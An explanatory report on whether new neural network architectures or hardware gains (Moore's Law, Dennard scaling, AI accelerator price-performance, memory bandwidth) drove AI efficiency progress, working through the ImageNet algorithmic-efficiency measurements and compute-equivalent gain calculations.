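# Moore's Law, neural network architectures and compute: what has driven AI progress, and what forecasters have assumed

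## What is being compared when architecture is set against hardware?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The calculation depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total for a training run its compute.

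A network's architecture is the structure of its layers and the way numbers flow between them. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across every part of an image. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text in order and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a whole passage at once and learns which words are relevant to each other. Chips have changed too. Moore's Law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, this doubling made arithmetic steadily cheaper.

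One reading of the last fifteen years is that in the 2010s, new architectures cut the computation needed for a given result faster than Moore's Law made computation cheaper, while later gains from new designs only kept pace with hardware or fell behind it, unless training compute grew as well. This reading combines several measurements and is not any single author's finding. The claim about the 2010s comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which reports a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over seven years, against 11-fold from Moore's Law. The claim about later gains comes largely from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that for language models on a small training budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms could have yielded only about a 20-fold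 gain, against 32-fold from Moore's Law.

The two results are weaker evidence than they seem that architecture once had a lead over hardware and then lost it. One is about photographs and the other about text, so some of the apparent slowdown comes from a change in what researchers measured. The decade covered by the 20-fold figure also overlaps heavily with the seven years covered by the 44-fold figure.

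The comparison is also older than the deep learning boom. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites a 2013 survey in which Katja Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation.

### Loss and scaling laws

Comparing two designs requires a measure of how good a trained model is, usually its loss. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes loss as how far a model's predictions were from reality. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's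 main evaluation text, with newer models below 0.8.

Loss falls as compute rises, and it does so regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it, a scaling law. In the version that OpenAI published in 2020, as Asterisk summarises it, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. That is a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, and it is a punishing one. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. (The simple formula also ignores a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and Gundlach and colleagues subtract an estimate of that floor before they fit their curves.)

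*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) treats training compute as proportional to the number of parameters active at each step multiplied by the number of steps. A developer can therefore use a larger compute budget for a bigger network, longer training, or both, and scaling laws normally assume that the developer has split it well.

### Turning a better design into a number

Every architecture has its own curve of loss against compute. If a new design's curve lies below the old one, the new design is better, but "lower loss by 0.2" means little to anyone outside the field. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. It was devised for techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and others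 have since applied it to training methods and architectures.

To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, researchers train the old and improved designs with the same amount of compute, C, and record the performance of each. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the compute the old design would have needed to match the improved one. Suppose that with 10²¹ FLOP the old design reaches a loss of 3.0 and the improved one reaches 2.8. If the old design would have needed 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 2.8, the gain is 5.

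That last quantity is often an extrapolation, because nobody wants to pay for a huge run of an obsolete model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often give only a lower bound, and they note that the answer holds only relative to a particular family of models. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, so a design might be worth 5-fold on a small run and 50-fold on a large one. Anyone who quotes one number for an innovation is therefore giving its gain at one level of compute, even if they don't say which.

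Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. In the example, the new design's 10²¹ FLOP therefore count as 5 × 10²¹ in old-design terms. OpenAI's summary of Hernandez and Brown's result likens this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could achieve more in 2019 than in 2012. An effective compute figure is meaningful only if the old design used as the unit is specified, just as a price index needs a base year.

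### Operations, prices and budgets

Much of the confusion about this subject comes from running three quantities together: the number of operations a result requires, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the number of dollars someone spends. Algorithms and data change the requirement. Hardware changes the price. The budget is a business decision. Together they give

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain

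Here is a case with invented numbers, over four years in which hardware follows a two-year doubling exactly:

| | Start | Four years later | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| Efficiency gain | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Effective compute | 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 |

We can also hold the result fixed instead of the ambition. The model that took 10²³ FLOP and a million dollars at the start takes 2 × 10²² FLOP four years later, because the algorithms are five times more efficient. Each operation is also four times cheaper because of better chips, so the model now costs 50,000 dollars, a 20-fold drop. If only the chips had improved, it would still have needed 10²³ FLOP and would have cost 250,000 dollars.

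Moore's Law does not reduce the number of operations needed for training. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so the full 44-fold reduction in the ImageNet result should be credited to algorithms, not just the 4-fold gain left after dividing by 11. The hardware saving comes on top. If price-performance doubled every two years, the cost of training would have fallen by 44 times 11, or nearly 500-fold.

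Dollar figures reflect even more factors than these. Hernandez and Brown cite DawnBench, a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only about 10-fold over four years. Cheaper cloud rental and better use of the chips' capacity account for part of the difference.

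Growth in training budgets can also far outweigh the gains from both architecture and hardware. Hernandez and Brown estimate that compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiply this by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a calculation they call more speculative than the rest of their paper. A doubling every two years accounts for only about a factor of 8 in the 300,000-fold growth. The remaining factor, above 37,000, has to come mostly from spending more and running many more chips in parallel.

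The factors being multiplied influence one another. As Brundage pointed out, faster hardware lets researchers try more ideas in the same time, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes indirectly from hardware. Software also helps hardware, because thousands of chips can't work on one network without code to coordinate them.

### Converting between rates

Authors report progress as a total gain, a yearly factor or a doubling time, so readers need to convert between them. For a total gain G over T years, the yearly factor is G to the power 1/T, and the doubling time is T divided by the base-2 logarithm of G. A doubling every two years is therefore 1.41x a year (the square root of 2) and 32x in ten years (2⁵).

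| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.83 | about 33,000 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | about 180 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |
| 28 months | 1.35 | about 20 |

Totals exaggerate differences and yearly factors hide them. The 20-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set against 32-fold from hardware sounds like a clear defeat for algorithms, yet it is 1.35x a year against 1.41x. Given how rough the estimate is, "about the same pace" is the fairer description. In the other direction, small differences in pace become enormous if they last. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 industrial and academic optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held fixed. That compounds to roughly 700,000-fold, while Moore's Law gave about 1,500-fold over the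 same period. (The man who designed the benchmark ran one of the companies whose software it measured, so some caution is in order.)

### Architecture is only part of "algorithmic progress"

Studies in this field seldom isolate architecture. They usually estimate algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That fall includes the effect of anything that made training more efficient. Epoch AI calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because better training data may account for most of the gain.

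Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026, sorts the improvements in language models into five kinds:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, including architecture but also the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the tokeniser (the rule for cutting up text)
- methods that make very long inputs practical
- engineering for particular hardware
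- better data
- changes that efficiency cannot really capture, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers

Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might split into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the core learning algorithm, 2.5x from hardware-specific engineering and 8x from better data. These are guesses that he did not check in detail, and he says he is not an expert. On that split, architecture accounts for only part of the 5x, so crediting it with the full 600x would greatly overstate its contribution.

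Patel and Han's 2026 essay, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separates model gains from data gains, but its model gains include those from optimisers and the starting values of the parameters as well as architecture. In the ImageNet comparison, better data cannot explain the 44-fold gain, because the models all trained on the same photographs. This difference is another reason not to treat the language-model figures as a continuation of the ImageNet result.

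### The choice of yardstick

Researchers can measure the same innovations and report different rates of progress, because each has to choose an old model as the baseline and a level of performance for new models to reach. The baseline matters even in the simplest case. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier in the ImageNet comparison, reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown note that if training had stopped there, their method would have given a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. That is still more than the 11-fold gain from Moore's Law, but ending AlexNet's training earlier would have reduced the estimate by about a third.

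The performance level chosen for the comparison hardly mattered in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at that of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015. The level matters more for language models. If a new design only shifts the curve of performance against compute sideways, the gain is the same at every level, but if it also makes the curve steeper, the gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues find that the move from LSTMs to Transformers made the curve steeper.

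A steeper scaling curve can make efficiency appear to improve every year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute, all using a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold, a growth rate of zero. Nothing is invented during the series, so the 63% comes entirely from using an old idea at larger scale. A forecaster who mistakes it for a rate of invention will expect new ideas that may not arrive.

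The hardware side of the comparison is also uncertain. The 11-fold and 32-fold figures are calculated from a doubling every two years over seven and ten years, not measured from chips, and people disagree about what is supposed to double. Moore wrote about transistors on a chip. The Computing Research Association's *architecture innovation accelerates artificial intelligence* (2020), reporting a talk by the computer architect David Patterson, states the law in terms of transistors per dollar and adds that it has slowed. OpenAI means the long-observed two-year doubling in operations per dollar, and concedes that one could instead use the actual price trend, which had recently slowed. The 11-fold figure overstates the hardware gain if chips fell short of the rule, and understates it if chips built for AI exceeded the rule.

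## How far has Moore's Law slowed, and what have AI chips gained since?

Moore stated his law twice, at two different rates, and the first version was largely about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the losses from defective chips exceed the savings. So in any given year, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, noted that it had roughly doubled every year, and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. By this standard, doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't count if each transistor costs more.

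Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause. Doubling every year since 1959 had multiplied the number of components on the most complex chips by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought that cleverness might give only another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

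That is the rate people now quote, though Asterisk dates it to 1965, ten years too early. The popular figure of 18 months comes from Moore's colleague David House, who was predicting chip performance, not transistor count. Moore reasoned in 1975 that engineers could keep making chips larger and the lines on them finer, but could remove wasted space only once. AI chips have since gone through something similar.

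### Dennard scaling and why it ended

House expected performance to outrun the transistor count because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. The usual transistor, a MOSFET, is a switch: a voltage on its gate, which sits on a thin layer of insulator, lets current flow through the silicon underneath. In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out how to shrink one. The recipe is to divide every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, k. For a typical generation k is about 1.4, and the consequences follow in order:

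1. The transistor's area falls by k², so twice as many fit on the same chip.
2. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and it keeps working as before.
3. The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by k. Its area is k² smaller, but the insulator is k times thinner, which works in the other direction.
4. The transistor switches k times faster, so the clock can run about 40% faster.
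5. The energy of one switch depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k³, to about 35% of its old value.
6. Each transistor uses a third of the energy per switch but switches 1.4 times as often, so its power halves. Twice as many transistors at half the power each leave the chip's total power where it was.

Each generation could therefore do about 2.8 times as much work for the same electricity and the same heat.

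Manufacturers never followed the recipe exactly. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, show that voltage had long fallen only with the square root of the gate's length, partly because the industry wanted to keep a 5-volt supply for as long as it could. Leakage then ended even this slower decline. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold or switching becomes slow. Lowering the supply therefore means lowering the threshold too. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

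For decades the leakage was too small to matter. It became a significant part of total power at the 90 nm generation, which used a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. (Manufacturers name each generation, or node, after a length in nanometres, but on recent chips that length no longer matches the size of any part.) Dennard and his co-authors concluded that lowering both voltages again would have raised total power for the same performance. The insulator had also reached its minimum thickness, which *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts at about seven atoms, because significant current leaks through the gate if the insulator is any thinner.

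With the voltage stuck, shrinking still works, but heat becomes the problem. For one generation at k = 1.4, the two regimes compare as follows, using the 2006 paper's rules for constant voltage:

| | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per operation | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | × 2 |

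Chips cannot be cooled if their power density doubles every generation. Intel cancelled two processor designs in 2004. Clock speeds stopped rising that year, according to Asterisk, or in 2007, according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*.

Dennard and colleagues also worked out an alternative in 2006, which was to lower the voltage a little, give up most of the gain in clock speed and put more processors on the chip. They projected that after two generations of shrinking, four times as many processors could run on the same power, each about 32% faster. Total throughput would rise 5.3 times, compared with 8 times under the original approach. This only helps if the work can be split into pieces that run at the same time, which is hard with much ordinary software. Neural networks split well because each layer consists of many multiplications that don't depend on one another,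 so AI lost less than most computing did when clock speeds stalled.

### Energy, density and cost

Clock speed was the first trend to break, and it did so abruptly, while energy efficiency kept improving at a slower rate. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend that began before silicon chips. When he and Samuel Naffziger returned to the data in 2016, they found a doubling about every 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives an 83-fold improvement and the later rate a 14-fold one. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* attributes the slower fall in switching energy to a slower fall in voltage.

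Transistor density has held up best. On leading chips it doubled roughly every two and a half years from the early 1970s to about 2021, slower than the two-year rule but steady. Processor designers have complained of a slowdown since around 2010, but TSMC and Samsung, the leading manufacturers, still claimed in 2019 to be keeping pace.

The most damaging claim is about cost. According to Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28 nm node and has risen since, to $2.16 at 3 nm, a level last seen around 2005. If that is right, Moore's law in its original form ended in 2011, whatever has happened to density. But the figures come from a consultancy, International Business Strategies, and Asterisk doesn't give the number of transistors that $2.16 buys. (It can't be one, since a large AI chip has tens of billions.)

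There is reason to doubt that the cost per transistor stopped falling altogether in 2011. *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites some industry analysts' prediction that TSMC's 3 nm process would cost more per transistor than its 5 nm process, and treats this as a sign that the trend might soon stop. The prediction would hardly have been notable if the cost had already been rising for a decade.

The prices of finished chips also suggest that transistors kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI's data for 2010 to 2023, described below, imply that the amount of 32-bit arithmetic a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Arithmetic speed per transistor on high-end graphics cards seems to have stayed roughly flat, although the data are poor. If both are right, a dollar bought many more transistors at the end of the period than at the start. Chip prices also include design, memory and profit, so they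 don't measure manufacturing cost, but the trend fits a slower decline in cost per transistor much better than no decline.

### What AI chips gained

Transistor trends matter here only for the arithmetic they make possible. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compiles the specifications of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023. These are chips that speed up machine learning, such as GPUs (originally graphics processors) and Google's TPUs. The figures below are for ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the ten-year factors are calculated from the doubling times.

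| Measure | Doubling time in years | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 2.1 | 27 |
| Operations per second | 2.3 | 20 |
| Operations per joule | 3.0 | 10 |
| Memory capacity | 4 | 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 | 5 |

The speed of AI chips grew at close to the pace of Moore's Law long after clock speeds on ordinary processors had stalled. Speed grew faster than energy efficiency, so the chips' power draw roughly doubled over ten years. The price figure is the least certain, because Epoch's range for the doubling time is 1.6 to 2.9 years, which implies a gain of between 11-fold and 76-fold over a decade. All the speeds are peaks from manufacturers' data sheets, and real training runs reach between 20% and 70% of the peak.

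The table leaves out a large gain from calculating with shorter numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so they can use formats such as 16-bit floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers. Manufacturers have built circuits for these formats, called tensor cores, that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Compared with 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, Epoch AI found average speed-ups of about 8x for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, 13x for 8-bit integers and 18x for 4-bit integers. Nvidia's H100 gains more than average, about 15x for 16-bit numbers and 30x for 8-bit. At one doubling every 2.3 years, an 8-fold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress. Training often can't use the shortest formats, because the model would lose accuracy.

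Gundlach and colleagues compare a 20-fold algorithmic gain at small scale with a 32-fold hardware gain, which assumes a doubling every two years for a decade. Epoch's price trend for 32-bit arithmetic gives a similar gain of 27-fold. But a developer who also moved to 16-bit tensor cores during that decade could gain perhaps another 8-fold, for roughly 200-fold in all. Moore's Law is therefore a conservative estimate of AI hardware gains, and a higher estimate would put small-scale algorithmic progress further behind.

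More recent measurements have not found a slowdown. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year. His *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* shows efficiency doubling about every two years, faster than in the 2023 study, although it tracks only the leading chips.

Using data on what buyers actually spent, Epoch AI (2026) found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which is a doubling every 21 months. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most new spending. One product cycle is weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in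 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which Epoch AI calculates as 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a doubling about every 21 months.

These prices reflect Nvidia's high margin as well as the technology. Most spending goes to Nvidia, so the average buyer gets less performance per dollar than the best-value chip on sale would provide. Stronger competition could improve price-performance for a while, even without better transistors.

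### Where the gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published the best-known breakdown. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100 of 2023, at 4,000 trillion. He splits the thousand-fold gain like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32-bit to 8-bit) | 16 |
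| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Shorter numbers help because the circuits that multiply them shrink faster than the numbers do. In Dally's figures for an older 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The 8-bit circuit also needs about 1/27 of the area.

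Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. A simple 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy used for arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction performs a block of multiplications with the same 30-picojoule overhead, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic.

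Chips that exploit sparsity skip multiplications by zero. If two parameters in each group of four are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications. This doubles the speed, but only for networks that developers have pruned to fit this pattern.

*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, uses the thousand-fold figure to argue that engineering ingenuity has replaced shrinking transistors as the source of gains. The law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The figure is flattering because it compares a 2012 chip using full 32-bit arithmetic with a 2023 chip using sparse 8-bit arithmetic, and it applies to inference, the running of a finished model. For training in 16-bit numbers without sparsity, the gain in peak speed between the same two chips was about 250-fold, from 4 trillion to 990 trillion operations per second.

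The small share that Dally attributes to transistors may also be too low. Epoch's ratios imply that the H100 performs about 66 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, 17 times as many as the K20X. Shorter numbers, tensor cores and sparsity can't explain that increase, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic uses none of them. The same thousand-fold gain can therefore be split equally well into factors of 17 from general growth of the chip, 30 from short formats and tensor cores, and 2 from sparsity. Most of the 17 must come from having far more transistors, with some help from higher power. Dally's slides don't define the factor of 2.5 for smaller transistors, which may describe only the improvement in each transistor and not the increase in how many fit on a chip. Denser chips also made room for the tensor cores. Specialisation contributed more than shrinking on either split, but by a much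 narrower margin on the second.

### What is left to gain

Much of this resembles the cleverness that Moore saw running out in 1975. The clearest case is instruction overhead, which has fallen from 2,000% of the useful work to between 16% and 22%. Removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the energy, so cutting overhead cannot provide another 12.5-fold gain.

Shorter number formats can still make chips a little more efficient, but from 8 bits only three halvings remain before a number is a single bit, and each one makes rounding harder to tolerate. Dally proposes making better use of the remaining bits. Ordinary 4-bit integers can be wrong by as much as 33% for small values, while a 4-bit format with logarithmic spacing keeps the worst error to 9%. He also proposes giving every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that one large value doesn't ruin the precision of all the others.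 A test chip using this second technique with 4-bit numbers reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, against about 9 for the H100 at 8 bits. The comparison favors the test chip, which was tiny, ran at its lowest voltage and worked on data that was half zeros. Even so, it suggests that efficiency can still rise before numbers can't be shortened any further.

For now, manufacturers can keep making gains by shrinking transistors. Asterisk cites estimates that photolithography (printing circuits with light) will reach its limits around 2030, and that silicon gates will reach their smallest workable size at about the same time. After that, designers could stack transistors in layers, which raises density without shrinking them but makes heat harder to remove.

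Software has also made chips faster, though data sheets don't show these gains. Dally reports that Nvidia sped up the same A100 chips by up to 2.5 times through software alone on MLPerf, a public benchmark of real training jobs. The newer H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in its first results, two and a half years earlier. Some of the software gain comes from getting closer to the chip's existing peak speed, so it too must run out on any one chip, though each new design offers a chance for more.

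Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff use the term "accelerator wall" for the general limit that once a chip fits its task closely, it can improve only as fast as its transistors do. The argument is strong for a fixed task but weaker for AI, because researchers can change the task to suit the chip, as they did when they learned to train networks with 16-bit numbers. Even so, a forecaster who extends Dally's thousand-fold gain by another decade would need new sources for most of the further gain.

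### The memory wall

A chip can calculate only as fast as memory supplies it with numbers, and memory speed has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its memory delivers 3.3 trillion bytes a second. Each 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the chip must perform about 600 operations for every number it fetches to run at full speed.

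Training can come close to this because it processes many examples together and reuses each parameter for all of them. When a chip generates text for a single user, it uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition per token before it needs the next, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies avoid this by serving many users at once.

Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. In Dally's figures, reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much as multiplying it. Reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuit takes 5 picojoules. A design that performs fewer multiplications but moves more data can therefore be slower and use more energy than the one it replaces.

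Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth for a long time. Asterisk, using a chart by Amir Gholami, reports that over twenty years arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold and memory bandwidth 30-fold, and bases a low forecast for compute growth on the difference. The bandwidth figure implies a doubling about every four years, which matches Epoch's estimate, but the arithmetic figure implies a doubling every 15 months. Epoch's estimate for arithmetic is a doubling every 2.3 years, which would give only about 400-fold growth over the same period. Shorter number formats could explain part of this discrepancy, but the 90,000-fold rise should not be taken as the normal pace of chip improvement. Even on Epoch's slower figures, arithmetic speed grows nearly 4 times as much as bandwidth every decade.

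Engineers can reduce the problem in several ways. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips in layers and connects them to the processor over many more wires. Asterisk puts the price of the most advanced kind at $120 per gigabyte, against about $3 for ordinary memory, and heat limits how many layers are practical. Better code can also reduce the traffic. FlashAttention, a way of computing the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other, produces the same output with fewer trips to memory and tripled the training speed of GPT-2. Asterisk describes that as an unusually favourable case, since this step makes up only about 20% of the cost of most large training runs. Shorter numbers also help, because a number with half the bits takes half the time to fetch.

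Developers can also spread a model over many chips, which combines their memory and bandwidth. They often have to, since just holding one copy of GPT-4 takes 20 GPUs, according to Dally. The chips must then exchange results constantly, so the links between them become the next constraint. The standard connection inside a computer, PCI Express, went from 32 to 128 gigabytes per second between 2011 and 2023, doubling every six years, which is even slower than memory. Nvidia's own NVLink reached 900 gigabytes per second on the H100, which is why Epoch AI recommends tracking these links as a separate measure of progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares chips for inference by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s.

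## Did new architectures outpace hardware between 2012 and 2019?

New architectures probably did outpace hardware in image recognition, at least if you compare the operations they saved with a doubling of hardware performance every two years. But the trend is based on only six networks, and better training procedures account for some of the gain that people usually credit to architecture.

### The ImageNet measurement

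Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the current interest in neural networks. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs.

They took public copies of well-known networks, trained most of them with standard settings, and noted how many passes through the photographs each one needed before it matched AlexNet. Training compute is then proportional to

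operations per photograph × number of photographs × passes

Training AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. Adjusting the parameters roughly triples the work, for a total of about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In 2019, EfficientNet-B0 matched AlexNet's accuracy after 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per image, for a total of about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 44 times less.

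Only six of the 16 networks in the comparison, including AlexNet, held the record for lowest compute. Their dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of these records.

| Network | Date | Billion operations per photograph | Passes needed | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.3 |
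| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 44 |

Most of the 44-fold gain came from needing fewer passes through the training data. EfficientNet used half as many operations per photograph as AlexNet and needed one twenty-second as many passes. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per photograph as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes that its total training compute was still lower.

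The number of passes depends on the training procedure as well as the network. AlexNet's procedure cuts the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, by a factor of ten every 30 passes. When Hernandez and Brown tried a similar stepped schedule on newer networks, many of them reached the target at pass 31, just after the first cut. So they made the learning rate fall gradually for every network they trained except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

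That is a large correction to a 44-fold result. The paper doesn't list which networks had reached the target at pass 31, but if all the intermediate record holders had, GoogLeNet's gain would be 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold, MobileNet's 3.9-fold instead of 11-fold, and ShuffleNet v2's 16-fold instead of 25-fold. A better schedule counts as algorithmic progress, but not as an improvement in architecture.

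EfficientNet's figure came from its developers, who reran the training for this comparison with a shorter warm-up (an initial period at a low learning rate). The step from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet therefore also combines a new design with a different training procedure.

Hernandez and Brown have some good reasons for thinking that 44-fold is an underestimate. Developers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching a low target quickly. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameter values than the original did. The comparison also leaves out any gain from AlexNet over older methods, which might have needed vastly more compute to reach the same accuracy. That gain is plausible but hard to quantify, and it belongs to the period up to 2012, not the seven years that followed.

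### What the new networks changed

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, architecture search and better scaling. They ran a few experiments to check this but relied mainly on less direct evidence, including what the networks' designers claimed.

Sparsity means leaving out connections that a network doesn't need. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of maps, called channels, each recording where some visual feature appears. Suppose a layer has 128 input channels, 128 output channels and filters that cover 3 × 3 points. An ordinary layer connects every input channel to every output channel, so each position in the image takes 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 multiplications.

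MobileNet splits this job in two. It applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel separately (1,152 multiplications), then mixes the channels at each point (16,384). The total of 17,536 is about an eighth of the original. Nearly all of these multiplications are in the mixing, so ShuffleNet divides the channels into groups and mixes only within each group. With four groups, mixing takes 4,096 multiplications and the whole layer takes 5,248. ShuffleNet then shuffles the channels so that the next layer mixes different channels together.

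GoogLeNet, which came earlier, approximated sparsity more loosely by using several small filters side by side instead of one large block. Its designers wanted calculations that existing chips could still do efficiently.

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers flowing through each layer to keep them in a steady range, which lets training take bigger steps without becoming unstable. Hernandez and Brown started most networks that had it at ten times the learning rate they used for the older GoogLeNet and VGG. Batch normalisation's inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match an existing network by a factor of 14. When Hernandez and Brown removed it from ShuffleNet, they couldn't get the network to learn at all, though they suspect careful initial values would have fixed this.

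A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The layer then only has to learn a correction to that input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. The ResNet family introduced the idea in 2015, and ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use it.

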